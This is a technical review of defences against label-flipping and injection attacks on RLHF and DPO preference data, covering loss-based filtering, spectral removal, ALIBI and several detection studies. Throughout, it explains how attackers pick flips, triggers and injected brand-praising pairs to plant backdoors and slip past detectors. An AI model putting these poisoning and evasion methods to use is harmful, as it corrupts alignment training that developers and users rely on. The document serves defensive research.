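In Wu and colleagues' version of loss outlier removal, the defender trains a reward model on all the data, deletes the $1.5 \times B$ pairs with the largest loss, and trains a new reward model on the rest. Here $B$ is the attack budget.

The method assumes that false labels will have a high loss even after the model has trained on them. In the wine-stain example, the honest label had a loss of 0.20 and the reversed one a loss of 1.70. If the reversed label is an isolated mistake among many honest comparisons of similar answers, the model will still predict the honest result, and the defender will find the mistake near the top of the list.

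Zeng and colleagues' experiments give some indirect support for this. They tested a method that works the opposite way, keeping the images with the highest loss early in training. It treats a low loss as suspicious because networks often learn backdoors quickly. With 20% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped at random, about 90% of the images it kept had false labels, so a high loss strongly indicated a random flip. But in the dataset where cats were relabelled as dogs, only about 31 of the 100 "dogs" with the highest loss were really cats, compared with 17 expected by chance. Deleting images with a high loss would have removed some of the mislabelled cats along with many genuine dogs.

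Targeted flips are harder to find because they are consistent with one another. Suppose an answer appears in 20 pairs and should lose all of them, but the attacker flips the labels on 15. The model learns that this answer usually wins, so the false labels have a low loss and the five correct ones have a high loss. The defender may then delete the correct labels and strengthen the attack.

Another problem arises if a flexible model fits every false label, as Wu and colleagues' neural network for Amazon reviews may do. All the losses then become small, and their order is little help in identifying the false labels. A linear model, or a neural network early in training, leaves larger differences in loss between the labels that fit the overall pattern and those that don't.

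Honest disagreement makes the list of suspicious pairs even less useful. Suppose 10 of 1,000 labels are false, and the reward model contradicts about 28% of the honest labels, as a clean model does on test pairs from HH-RLHF. About 277 honest pairs then also have a high loss. If the falsely labelled pairs have no higher losses than these, deleting the 15 pairs with the highest loss will remove only about 5% of the false labels.

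The defender uses $B$ to decide how many pairs to delete, but a real developer would not know $B$. In the language-model experiment, about 90 false labels were enough for a completely successful attack, so the defender would delete 135 pairs. A developer who expected only 30 false labels would delete 45 pairs and leave at least half of the false labels in place. A developer who feared that 5% of the 30,000 labels were false would delete 2,250 pairs, at least 2,160 of them unpoisoned. Wu and colleagues' results for this defence are therefore probably better than a developer could expect in practice.

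### ALIBI and label differential privacy

*Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (Malek, Mironov and colleagues, 2021) introduced ALIBI for datasets in which only the labels are secret. In the paper's example, an advertising network knows who saw an advertisement and where, but only the advertiser knows whether that person then bought something. The network needs the purchase data to train a model, but the model should not reveal whether any particular person bought something.

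Label differential privacy makes this requirement precise. Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that contain the same examples and differ in a single label. A randomised training procedure $M$ satisfies the definition if, for every such pair of datasets and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that changing one label barely changes the probability of any result. The term $\delta$ allows a small exception to this limit, but in ALIBI it is zero.

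The same limit applies to an attacker, because flipping a label turns one such dataset into the other. Suppose that with honest data, a harmful answer has a 1% chance of being ranked first by the reward model. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a single flipped label can raise that chance to at most $e \times 1\%$, or about 2.7%. This limit holds whichever label the attacker flips, and the defender doesn't have to find the flipped label.

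#### Adding the noise and correcting for it

ALIBI first writes each label as a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. For a preference pair, this gives $(1,0)$ if the first output won and $(0,1)$ if the second won. The defender then adds noise to each number, drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and occasionally produces large values. The scale of the noise is $\lambda = 2/\varepsilon$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise. The defender adds this noise only once, before training, and training never uses the original labels.

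The noisy numbers $(o_1, o_2)$ are no longer a proper label and may even be negative. During training, Bayes' rule combines them with the model's current prediction to estimate which output the original label favoured. In the notation of a reward model, the estimated probability $q$ that it favoured the first output satisfies

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) + \frac{|o_1| - |o_1 - 1| + |o_2 - 1| - |o_2|}{\lambda}.$$

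The difference between the scores is the model's current prediction, and the fraction is the evidence from the noisy label. The defender trains the model towards $q$ instead of 0 or 1, and recalculates $q$ from the same noisy numbers as the model improves. This causes no further loss of privacy, because the recalculation doesn't use the original label.

In the wine-stain example, the score gap is 1.5 in favour of the salt answer, and an attacker has reversed the label to $(0,1)$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise scale is 2. If the noise turns the label into $(0.4, 1.1)$, the evidence is $-1.2/2 = -0.6$, which reduces the gap to 0.9 and gives $q \approx 0.71$. The false label would normally push the model's probability for the salt answer towards 0, but here it pushes it from 0.82 towards only 0.71.

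The fraction is at most $2/\lambda$ in size, which equals $\varepsilon$. In this example, the most damaging possible noise would reduce the gap to 0.5 and $q$ to about 0.62. The slope of the loss would be at most +0.20, compared with +0.82 for an ordinary reversed label. Honest labels also lose influence, with their slope shrinking from −0.18 to at most about −0.11.

That limit applies to each training step, and over many passes the same evidence can repeatedly push the model in one direction. The guarantee for the finished model depends on the noise, which reverses some labels. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and two possible labels, the formula gives the noisy evidence a 47% chance of still supporting the original label, a 23% chance of supporting the opposite one, and a 30% chance of supporting neither.

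#### Why many flips overcome the protection

The noise affects honest and false labels equally, so it cannot correct an imbalance between them. If an attacker flips all 20 labels on a harmful answer, then after adding noise with $\varepsilon = 1$, about nine will still favour the answer, five will oppose it and six will favour neither, so the answer still wins more comparisons than it loses. If the attacker flips only one label, that label is more likely than not to have no effect or work against the attacker.

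The formal guarantee weakens in the same way. Changing $k$ labels one at a time means applying the definition $k$ times, and each change multiplies the limit by another factor of $e^\varepsilon$. With $\delta = 0$, this gives

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_k) \in S],$$

where $D_k$ differs from $D$ in $k$ labels. With $\varepsilon = 1$, an outcome that has a 1% chance on honest data can reach 7.4% after two flips, 20% after three and 55% after four. After five, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer rules anything out. These are worst-case limits, so ALIBI may reduce the success of a real attack with many more flips, but the theorem gives no assurance that it will.

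To keep the probability of the same outcome below 50% after the language-model attack's 90 flips, the defender would need an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.043. This would add noise with a standard deviation of about 65 to labels that started as 0 or 1. A reward model could learn very little from labels that noisy unless it had an enormous number of them.

Malek and colleagues' image experiments show how much accuracy even moderate protection costs. A similar network trained on CIFAR-10 without noise reaches about 95.5%.

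| $\varepsilon$ | Standard deviation of the noise | CIFAR-10 accuracy with ALIBI | Largest factor by which one label can raise a probability |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8.0 | 0.35 | 94.0% | About 3,000 |
| 2.1 | 1.35 | 84.2% | About 8 |
| 1.0 | 2.83 | 71.0% | About 2.7 |

The setting that preserves accuracy gives almost no formal protection, even against a single flipped label. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the guarantee covers a few flips, but the network is wrong more than a quarter of the time. Preference labels have two values instead of ten, so a reward model would not lose accuracy at exactly the same rate. Wu and colleagues do not report how much noise they used, so it is difficult to tell how strong a version of ALIBI they tested.

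Malek and colleagues ran one test that resembles poisoning. They gave 1,000 training images random false labels, then tried to guess each false label from the trained network's predictions. They chose between the label they had used and another wrong one, and skipped images on which the network was not confident. With $\varepsilon = 8$ on CIFAR-10, their results imply that about 95–98% of the guesses were correct, so the network had learned many of the false labels. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the results were compatible with no memorisation. But the false labels were random and didn't support a common goal, so even the result at $\varepsilon = 1$ doesn't show that ALIBI would stop a coordinated attack.

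The same paper also describes PATE-FM, which trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the data and uses their noisy votes to label examples for a final model. A false label can directly affect only one teacher. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, PATE-FM memorised fewer false labels than ALIBI at similar accuracy, but it needed 1,000 to 1,500 times as much computation. Wu and colleagues did not test it on preference data.

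### Assumptions about the poisoned data

Each defence works only if the poison has a particular property, and the defender must choose a setting that depends on how much poison there is or how much accuracy they are willing to lose.

| Defence | Assumption about the poisoned data | What the defender must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral outlier removal | Poisoned examples lie far from clean ones along the direction in which the features vary most | An upper limit on the number of poisoned examples |
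| Meta-Sift | Poison is a minority, and a model trained on clean data predicts it badly | How many examples to keep |
| Loss outlier removal | False labels still have a high loss after the model has trained on them | The attack budget, B |
| ALIBI | The attacker controls so few labels that limiting the influence of each one also limits their combined effect | The amount of noise |

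## What the four defences achieved in each domain

ALIBI was the only defence that clearly reduced attack success in more than one domain, but it did not reduce it for the language model. Loss outlier removal was nearly as effective as ALIBI on Atari but had little effect elsewhere, and spectral outlier removal rarely had much effect. Wu and colleagues describe the results mostly in words, with exact figures only for the language model and Amazon.

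| Domain | Spectral outlier removal | Loss outlier removal | ALIBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 0.3% of labels flipped | No significant effect | No significant effect | No effect |
| MuJoCo | Little effect in most cases | Little effect in most cases | Helped on Hopper and Walker2D, but not on Reacher |
| Atari | Generally ineffective | Usually close to ALIBI | Best of the three, but limited, especially at 10% |
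| Amazon, 10% of labels flipped | Not particularly effective | Not particularly effective | Promotion success fell from 100% to about 60%, demotion success to about 40% |

Meta-Sift is missing from the table because Wu and colleagues describe no separate result for it. They left it out of the language-model experiment because it needs too much computation. They list it among the defences for the other domains but don't compare it with the rest in their discussion. They do say that attacks on MuJoCo remained fairly successful against all of the defences when the attacker flipped 10% of the labels, but this doesn't show whether Meta-Sift was better or worse than ALIBI.

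### The language model

With only about 90 flipped labels, promotion and demotion attacks were still nearly 100% effective against spectral outlier removal, loss outlier removal and ALIBI.

Loss outlier removal failed even though the defender knew the attack budget. Its 135 deletions could have removed every false label with 45 to spare, but enough false labels must have survived for the attack to work.

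### Why false labels that agree are hard to remove

The repeated answers in this dataset offer a likely explanation. The numbers that follow are an illustration, not results from the experiment.

In the earlier example, a harmful answer loses all 20 of its comparisons until an attacker flips every label. A rank-by-distance attack would flip these pairs first, since an exact copy of the target is at distance zero from it. The reward model can then fit all 20 false labels by giving the answer a high score. If training stops when the answer scores 3 points more than its typical opponent, the model gives a typical false label a probability of $\sigma(3)$, or about 0.95, and the loss is about 0.05. An honest label on a pair with equal scores has a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, so loss outlier removal deletes the honest pair before the false ones.

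In a dataset of 30,000 pairs, the defender would use up its 135 deletions long before reaching the false labels. Even if the reward model were undecided or wrong on only 0.5% of the honest pairs, about 150 of them would have a higher loss than the falsely labelled pairs, and real reward models are wrong far more often than that.

The defence would have worked better if the attacker had flipped only a few of the 20 labels. If all the opponents are equally good and the attacker flips $k$ labels, the best-fitting gap between the answer and its opponents is $\ln\frac{k}{20-k}$. This gap gives the following losses.

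| Labels flipped out of 20 | Fitted gap | Loss of each false label | Loss of each honest label |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | −2.20 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 5 | −1.10 | 1.39 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 15 | 1.10 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 18 | 2.20 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

The changeover comes when half of the labels on that answer are false. The poisoning rate for the whole dataset hardly matters.

ALIBI's noise doesn't overturn the 20 labels either. If it simply reversed a fifth of all labels at random, about 16 of the 20 would still favour the harmful answer, and the attacker would have about a 0.3% chance of losing the majority.

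ALIBI's correction step then helps the attacker. The developer knows that the noise reverses about a fifth of the labels, so four dissenting labels out of 20 are what one would expect if all 20 had originally favoured the answer. As training repeats the correction, the estimates tend to move back towards a unanimous win. The correction recovers a consistent set of false labels in the same way that it recovers useful information from noisy honest labels.

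Spectral outlier removal at least has a shared pattern to detect, because the same answer is now the preferred one in all 20 pairs. But even the full set of 90 flipped pairs is a very small group. The group would need to lie about 18 standard deviations from the rest of the data to add as much variation as the data already have along their main direction.

This explanation fits the results, but Wu and colleagues don't report how many of the 90 false labels each defence removed. Counting them would be a simple way to check whether the deleted pairs were honest.

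Two later studies, using different attacks, found that similar scores separated poisoned from clean data poorly. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-7B on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned to make the model refuse certain requests. Deleting the half of the data with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poison, about the same as deleting half at random. The paper suggests that the poisoned examples did not have unusually high loss because the model had already learned to refuse requests in earlier training. This cause differs from having 20 labels that agree with one another, but in both cases the model fits the poison easily.

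*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested detection on preference data for image generators. One detector flagged pairs in which the preferred image outscored the rejected one by an unusually small margin, or scored below it. For a Bradley-Terry model, this is equivalent to flagging the pairs with the highest loss, because the loss depends only on the margin. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean pairs, the detector caught 4.5% of the poisoned ones, slightly fewer than random flagging would. A detector that used only the preferred image's score caught 8.6%. The attack used optimised perturbations instead of flipped labels, so these rates may not apply to label flips.

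### Robot control and Atari

In most of the MuJoCo tests, neither spectral outlier removal nor loss outlier removal made a significant difference. ALIBI was considerably more effective on Hopper and Walker2D, but not on Reacher.

The set-up doesn't explain why ALIBI helped on the two walking robots but not on Reacher, the robot arm. All three tasks had the same number of training pairs and the same small network, and Reacher and Walker2D were about equally vulnerable to promotion attacks without a defence. The cause is presumably in the data, but Wu and colleagues don't offer an explanation. A developer who had tried ALIBI on the walking robots would have had good reason to expect it to work on the arm too.

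On Atari, ALIBI was consistently the most effective defence, and loss outlier removal was usually about as effective. Both had a fairly limited effect, particularly when the attacker flipped 10% of the labels.

Loss outlier removal may have done better on Atari because those networks made only 100 passes through their training data, compared with 2,000 for the MuJoCo networks. Longer training gives a network more opportunity to fit isolated false labels. This explanation is a guess, because the two domains also differ in their inputs and network designs, and Wu and colleagues did not vary the number of passes. Ranking the pairs by loss at several points during training would be an easy way to test it.

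### Amazon reviews

ALIBI's clearest success was on Amazon. When the attacker flipped 10% of the labels (450 of 4,500), ALIBI reduced the success rate of a promotion attack from 100% to about 60%, and of a demotion attack from 100% to about 40%.

Against the undefended neural network, an attacker could reach 60–70% success by flipping 1% of the labels, or 45. If the 60% figure with ALIBI is for the same network, the defence forced the attacker to flip about ten times as many labels for a similar result, which would be a serious obstacle for one or two dishonest annotators. However, Wu and colleagues don't state in their discussion whether the figure is for the neural network or the linear model, and the linear model was harder to attack to begin with.

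After an undefended attack, a recommendation system using these scores might rank the target review first. With promotion success at 60%, it probably would not, but its ranking would still be badly wrong.

### Protection or lost accuracy

Wu and colleagues report how the attacks affected test accuracy, but for the defences they report only attack success. This is a serious gap, especially for ALIBI, whose noise can reduce accuracy even on clean data.

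If a defence added so much noise that the reward model learned nothing, the model would score every output at random. The target would then outrank half of the other outputs on average. A promotion or demotion attack that had succeeded 100% of the time would therefore appear to succeed only 50% of the time, even though the defence had made the reward model useless.

ALIBI's results on Amazon, 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion, lie on either side of that 50%. Without an accuracy figure, we can't tell how much of the drop came from resisting the attack and how much from the reward model learning less overall. The results don't show that the model became useless, and it would be surprising if a reasonable amount of noise had done that.

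The result on Walker2D is more encouraging. Without a defence, promotion succeeded only just over 50% of the time, even with 10% of the labels flipped. Random scores would have produced about the same rate, so if ALIBI lowered it substantially, the reward model must have kept some of the information in the unflipped labels. Wu and colleagues describe ALIBI as considerably more effective on this task, but they give no separate figure for promotion.

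Deletion can also reduce accuracy. When the attacker flips 10% of the labels, loss outlier removal deletes 15% of the dataset, so at least a third of the deleted pairs are honest. On MuJoCo, which has only 1,250 pairs, this would remove almost 190. Many of the honest pairs deleted would be close or unusual comparisons, because those tend to have the highest loss.

A fair test of ALIBI would report attack success and clean accuracy together at several noise levels. A developer could then see, for example, whether cutting promotion success to 60% lowers accuracy by one percentage point or by 20.

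### The attacks the defences faced

Wu and colleagues tested the defences against one attack for each type of reward model, chosen as the most effective on that type. For the neural networks, they used the rank-by-distance attack that compares inputs directly. For the linear Amazon model, it was the gradient-based attack that starts from an already trained network.

The paper's results without defences support that choice of attack better in some domains than in others. On the Amazon neural network, comparing inputs directly was clearly the best method. In MuJoCo, gradient-based attacks were stronger at higher poisoning rates. On Atari, the chosen attack was the best of the three rank-by-distance methods for Qbert but the worst for Breakout. The defences may therefore look more successful on Breakout, and on MuJoCo at 10% poisoning, than they would have against the strongest attack.

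A different attack could also change which defence works best. Rank-by-distance attacks flip pairs that resemble one another, so the flipped pairs may form a cluster that spectral outlier removal can detect. A gradient-based attack chooses pairs for their effect on training, so its flipped pairs may be more scattered. Spectral outlier removal was already weak against rank-by-distance attacks, which should have suited it better.

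None of the attacks was designed with the defence in mind. An attacker who expected loss outlier removal could target answers that appear in few comparisons and flip most of the labels on each. This limitation weakens the favourable results more than the unfavourable ones. ALIBI's improvement on Amazon might shrink or disappear against an attacker who planned for it, while a defence that already failed is unlikely to do better.

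The language-model result comes from a single run. Chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, because the run tested both promotion and demotion against three defences, and the attacks remained highly effective in every case. But it used only one dataset, one model and one poisoning rate, so it doesn't show whether the same defences would help against 30 false labels instead of 90, or on a dataset with fewer repeated answers.

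Wu and colleagues also tested the defences only on the reward model, and ran RLHF only with undefended poisoned rewards. A partial defence might have a larger or smaller effect after RLHF, because RLHF pushes the language model towards the highest-scoring answers. The language model may rarely produce the target if a defence moves it from first place to the middle of the ranking, but may still produce it often if the defence moves it only to second.

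### Tests on newer models

The defence results date from the first version of the paper in February 2024, and the October revision repeats them without new tests. No later study seems to have retested these four defences on reward models built from language models newer than LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in early 2023.

Recent research on label flipping has often concentrated on attacks. Kusaka and colleagues, who study the cost of an attack, cite the earlier experiments as evidence that existing defences offer limited protection. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also studies label flips, in training on a fixed set of preferences. It points out that an attacker has difficulty choosing the best flips because the effect of a single flip on the trained model is hard to predict.

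A retest could show stronger or weaker protection. A larger reward model may fit repeated false labels even more easily, which would make loss outlier removal less useful. But a larger and more varied dataset would contain fewer comparisons of the same answer, so the attacker would have to rely on pairs that only resemble the target. Testing a newer model on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K before and after removing the repeated answers would separate these two effects.

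## Three tests of detection in language-model preference data

Wu and colleagues measured how well an attack worked after a defence, but not how many false labels the defence had found. Three language-model studies from 2023 and 2024 address detection more directly. One group flipped labels to make a chatbot long-winded, another put backdoors into models trained with DPO, and a third injected pairs that praised or criticised a named company or group. All three used models from early 2024 or before, with 13 billion parameters or fewer.

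### Label flips that barely change the loss

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RankPoison, an attack meant to make the final model give longer answers. Longer answers cost more because AI companies usually charge by the length of the text. Four of the five researchers also worked on the four-domain experiment, so the two studies are not fully independent.

The attacker can only flip labels, and chooses them in three steps:

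1. Find the pairs in which the preferred answer is shorter than the rejected one.
2. Keep only pairs to which a clean reward model gives similar scores, from the quarter of the dataset with the smallest gaps.
3. Flip the remaining pairs with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

The second step is meant to keep the model's answers safe, so that nobody notices the attack. It also hides the flips from a defence that looks for a high loss. If the clean model scores the true winner $g$ points above the loser, flipping the label raises the loss by exactly

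$$-\log\sigma(-g) + \log\sigma(g) = g.$$

In the wine-stain example, the loss increased by 1.5. With a gap of 0.2, it would rise only from 0.60 to 0.80, and many honest labels have a loss above 0.80.

Wang and colleagues used the harmlessness labels from a dataset of about 330,000 pairs, so flipping 5% of them changes about 16,500 labels. They trained a reward model based on LLaMA-7B, then trained the language model with PPO. For comparison, they also flipped 5% of the labels at random among the pairs whose rejected answer was longer. In a 2024 revision, they added a basic loss filter, which deletes the 5% of pairs with the highest loss.

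| Preference data | Prompts with a longer answer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean | – | 7.41% |
| 5% random flips | 57.09% | 13.65% |
| 5% RankPoison flips | 73.10% | 9.90% |
| RankPoison flips, then the loss filter | 65.31% | 11.96% |

Two equally wordy models would each give the longer answer about half the time. Against that 50% baseline, the filter removed only about a third of the attack's effect. The filtered model was still wordier than the model trained on unfiltered random flips.

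The filter also made the answers less safe. The attack raised the share of harmful answers by about 2.5 percentage points over the clean model, and after filtering the increase was about 4.6 points. A likely reason is that the filter deleted mostly honest pairs. Even if a trained model contradicted only a tenth of the honest training pairs, about 31,000 honest pairs would be candidates for the 16,500 deletions. Some of the deleted honest pairs probably contained safety information that the model had not yet learned. Chance variation in training could also explain part of the two-point difference.

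Wang and colleagues don't report what share of the flipped pairs the filter caught. That share can't be calculated from the fall from 73% to 65%, because the attack's effect isn't proportional to the number of flips. With 1% of the labels flipped, the poisoned model gave the longer answer less than half the time, and the attack worked only when at least 3% were flipped.

Hiding the flips weakens the attack's effect on answer length. Without the second step, the poisoned model gave longer answers to 82% of prompts, and its answers averaged 116 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 86 for the full attack and 63 for the clean model. But harmful answers rose to 16.67%, and the reward model's accuracy on safety fell from 69.9% to 65.8%, compared with a drop of only one point with the second step. A loss filter might work better against the cruder attack, since its flips can include pairs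 with a large gap.

The hidden version also requires the attacker to measure the gaps with a clean reward model, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is hard to obtain in practice. A dishonest annotator without one could still approximate the choice of pairs by flipping only close comparisons in which one answer is much longer.

### Anomaly detectors against backdoors in DPO

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues tried a wider range of detectors in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2025, first posted in 2024). They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with DPO on the 42,537 pairs in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. They planted a backdoor for harmful answers using Rando and Tramèr's method, which adds a trigger to the end of a prompt and flips the label.

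#### Choosing the pairs to poison

Their most effective attack chooses pairs in the opposite way to RankPoison. The attacker trains a model on clean data and calculates the DPO equivalent of the reward gap for each pair:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The attacker then poisons the pairs with the largest gaps, where the clean model is most certain which answer is better. Reversing a label affects training most on these pairs. For example, the slope of the loss is 0.98 out of a possible 1 at a gap of 4, compared with 0.55 at a gap of 0.2.

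GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request). After five passes through the data, Llama 2 7B scored 3.42 with 0.5% of the pairs (about 212) poisoned in this way. When the poisoned pairs were chosen at random, the score was only 2.26 at 0.5%, and 4% of the pairs had to be poisoned to reach 3.43.

The score of 3.42 at 0.5% is a partial success, since a score of 3 means that the model engages with the request without obvious prohibited content. After only two passes, the score was 2.09, close to the 1.99 with random selection. On Mistral 7B, the large increase came between 0.5% and 1%, where the attack's score on a clean reward model after five passes rose from 1.62 to 4.57.

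The choice of pairs also depends on the model. The top 0.5% of pairs for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%, while Llama's had almost no overlap with either. An attacker who doesn't know which model the developer will train would therefore lose much of the advantage over random selection.

#### What the detectors found

Pathmanathan and colleagues ran the detectors on data in which 5% of the pairs, or about 2,130, were poisoned. This is ten times the smallest rate at which they report a successful attack.

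| Detector | Data used to find the poison | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral outlier removal | Internal representations from each of the last two layers | Mistral 7B | Poisoned and clean pairs did not separate |
| Gradient clustering | Last-layer gradients, sorted into 5 or 10 groups | Llama 7B | Only groups of 1–5 pairs were mostly poison |
| High-loss removal | The 10% of pairs with the highest loss | Mistral 7B | Missed most of the poison in all three attacks tested |
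| Low-loss removal | The pairs with the lowest loss | Mistral 7B | Caught 60% of the poison chosen by gap size, but missed most of the poison in the other two attacks |

The spectral result is stronger evidence against the method than the failure in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Pathmanathan and colleagues took their features from the last layers of the trained language model instead of a text embedding, and their poison had a fixed trigger. Both conditions are closer to those Tran and colleagues designed the defence for, but the defence still failed to separate the poison.

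A likely explanation is that topic, length and style vary much more between prompts than the trigger does, so the main direction of variation has little to do with the backdoor. Detection should be even harder at lower poisoning rates.

Gradient clustering, a related method, groups pairs by their gradients, meaning the change each pair would make to the model's parameters. In earlier work on images, effective poison had unusual gradients early in training, so a defender could remove it by deleting the small, isolated groups. In the DPO experiment, the poison was spread among the large groups, and deleting every group that was mostly poison would have removed only a handful of the roughly 2,130 poisoned pairs.

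#### The partial success of low-loss removal

The 60% catch rate, the best detection result in the study, probably arises because the attacker chooses pairs with a large difference between the good and the bad answer, which also makes the attack efficient. A model that has learned the trigger can easily tell those answers apart and prefers the bad one, so it fits the false label with very low loss. The trigger also lets the model do this without contradicting the honest labels on ordinary prompts.

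But removing 60% of the poisoned pairs is unlikely to be enough. If the filter deleted 10% of the data, about 850 poisoned pairs would remain among 38,300, or 2.2%. That is more than four times the rate at which the attack began to work on Llama 2. The filter would also have deleted about 3,000 honest pairs. Pathmanathan and colleagues don't report retraining a model after any of the deletions, so the remaining effect of the attack is unknown. It could be smaller than expected at a 2.2% poisoning rate if the filter removes the most influential pairs first.

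A defender would also have to know whether to delete the pairs with the highest loss or those with the lowest. High-loss removal missed the poison that low-loss removal caught, and neither worked well against random flips or against pairs the attacker had chosen by gradient direction.

The conference version, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025), states that the attacks "can evade the existing data anomaly detection methods". Its results support this for the detectors the researchers ran, except for low-loss removal against one attack. They didn't test methods that look for the trigger in the text. A fixed phrase at the end of 5% of the prompts is an obvious thing to search for, although a less regular trigger would be harder to find.

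#### Checking the prompts

Pathmanathan and colleagues also recommend checking whether anyone has altered the prompts. Judging by their figures, this could help more than any of the detectors. Without a trigger, even an attacker who chose the pairs by gap size might have to flip 25% of the labels to make the model harmful in general. If the developer sends annotators the prompts, a program can compare the returned prompts with the originals and reject any that differ.

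This check is easy to run and doesn't require a judgement about anyone's preferences. But it doesn't work for data such as HH-RLHF, where the annotators write the prompts, because there is no original to compare them with. It also doesn't stop an attack with a narrower goal. In one test, RankPoison used a word already in the prompts as its trigger, flipping labels only on questions that contained "How". The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean model to 70% of prompts that began with "How", and to 54% of other prompts.

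### Injected pairs with plausible labels

Baumgärtner and colleagues claim that detection is ineffective against their injected pairs because the poisoned preferences are hard to distinguish from clean ones.

For each chosen name, a language model rewrites an existing preferred answer in two ways, one expressing the view that the attacker intends and the other the opposite view. The attacker then builds three types of pair:

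- the intended view beats an answer that annotators had originally rejected
- the intended view beats the opposite view
- an originally rejected answer beats the opposite view

The researchers tried positive and negative views of six names on two datasets, for 24 combinations. They added 2,000 pairs to the 43,835 in part of HH-RLHF (4.6%) and 3,500 to the 348,718 in Stanford Human Preferences, or SHP (1%). They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model, then trained an 11-billion-parameter language model with three rounds of best-of-N, choosing from 32 answers to each prompt.

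An attack counted as successful if the mentions increased over the rounds and the intended view appeared in at least 10% of the final answers. Eighteen of the 24 attacks succeeded. All six positive attacks on HH-RLHF ended above 99%. Negative attacks were less reliable, and five of them ended at 3% or lower. The reward models' accuracy on clean pairs stayed at about 72% throughout.

#### The evidence for the detection claim

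Baumgärtner and colleagues concluded that anomaly detection and clustering would not easily filter out the poisoned answers, but they didn't run a detector. They inferred this by comparing each poisoned answer with the preferred answer it was based on, using a text embedding and a measure of shared word sequences. Both showed high similarity.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. A detector needs some consistent difference between poisoned and clean data, and two sets of texts can be very similar overall even if every text in one contains a particular name. Their other measurements do show differences in how often each word or word fragment appears. In HH-RLHF, the KL divergence between these frequencies was 0.151 for preferred and rejected answers, and 0.271 for preferred and poisoned answers. In SHP, the figures were 0.108 and 0.319.

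Length was also a clue on HH-RLHF, where the poisoned answer was longer than the original preferred answer about 77% of the time. This is weak evidence that any single pair is poisoned, because unpoisoned answers vary in length too. On SHP, where answers are generally longer, the difference was much smaller.

High similarity between poisoned and original answers could even help a defender. The attacker adds the new pairs without removing the old ones, so the same prompt has both an original answer and a close copy that mentions Coca Cola. In one example, about avoiding wrinkles, the poisoned answer repeats the original in full and adds a comparison with the company's record of preventing thirst. A search for near-duplicate answers to the same prompt might find many of these copies. Counting names could also reveal that one company appears thousands of times in a dataset about unrelated subjects.

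The study didn't test these searches, so their success rate is unknown. An attacker could evade the search for near-duplicates by writing answers from scratch or publishing a complete dataset with the originals left out. Using several names would make the count less conspicuous. But these changes would take more work, and the published experiments don't show that the attack would remain as effective.

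The poison is hard to detect from the reward model's accuracy, but the strongest attacks are easy to notice in the finished model's behaviour. A developer who read twenty answers would notice that nearly all of them mention Coca Cola. The researchers acknowledge that the attack can be too aggressive, and suggest that a real attacker might limit the mentions to certain prompts.

#### Checking the injected labels

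The results for clean reward models support the claim better. Baumgärtner and colleagues measured how often a reward model trained only on clean data agrees with each type of label. They used held-out pairs, but the figures show roughly what would happen if a developer used a trusted reward model to check the poisoned training data.

| Pair | Clean model agrees, HH-RLHF | Clean model agrees, SHP |
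|---|---:|---:|
| Honest pairs | 71.8% | 72.6% |
| Intended view beats rejected answer | 57.7% | 79.9% |
| Intended view beats opposite view | 49.7% | 49.3% |
| Rejected answer beats opposite view | 42.3% | 20.1% |

On SHP, the clean model agrees with the most common type of injected label more often than with honest labels, so checking the labels of these pairs would make them look better than the rest of the dataset. They make up 2,000 of the 3,500 injected pairs.

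Pairs that prefer an originally rejected answer to one expressing the opposite view of the name are much more suspicious on SHP, where the clean model disagrees with the label on 80% of them. The attacker needs contrasting pairs like these to control whether the model praises or criticises the name. Without them, the reward model still learned to prefer answers containing the name, whichever view they expressed. An attacker who only wants the name mentioned can therefore leave out these pairs, which are the most detectable part of the poison.

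Across all types of injected pairs, weighted by the number of each type, the clean model would contradict about 48% on HH-RLHF and 39% on SHP, compared with 28% and 27% of honest pairs. Still, only about 7 of every 100 flagged pairs would be poisoned on HH-RLHF, and between 1 and 2 on SHP. These estimates are generous to the defence because they assume that the developer already has a clean reward model.

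### Separate data for the reward model and fine-tuning

Baumgärtner and colleagues propose training the reward model and doing the initial fine-tuning on data from different sources, instead of relying on detection. Developers often use one public preference dataset for both. If that dataset is poisoned, the language model learns from the preferred answers to mention the name, and the reward model learns from the pairs to choose those mentions.

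Best-of-N can make a rare mention common. If 1% of a model's answers contain a name, more than a quarter of batches of 32 answers will contain it at least once, so a reward model that always chose such an answer would raise the rate to over 25% in one round. In the positive attack about refugees on HH-RLHF, the intended view appeared in 3.1% of answers after fine-tuning, then in 20.2%, 78.6% and 99.7% after three successive rounds of best-of-N.

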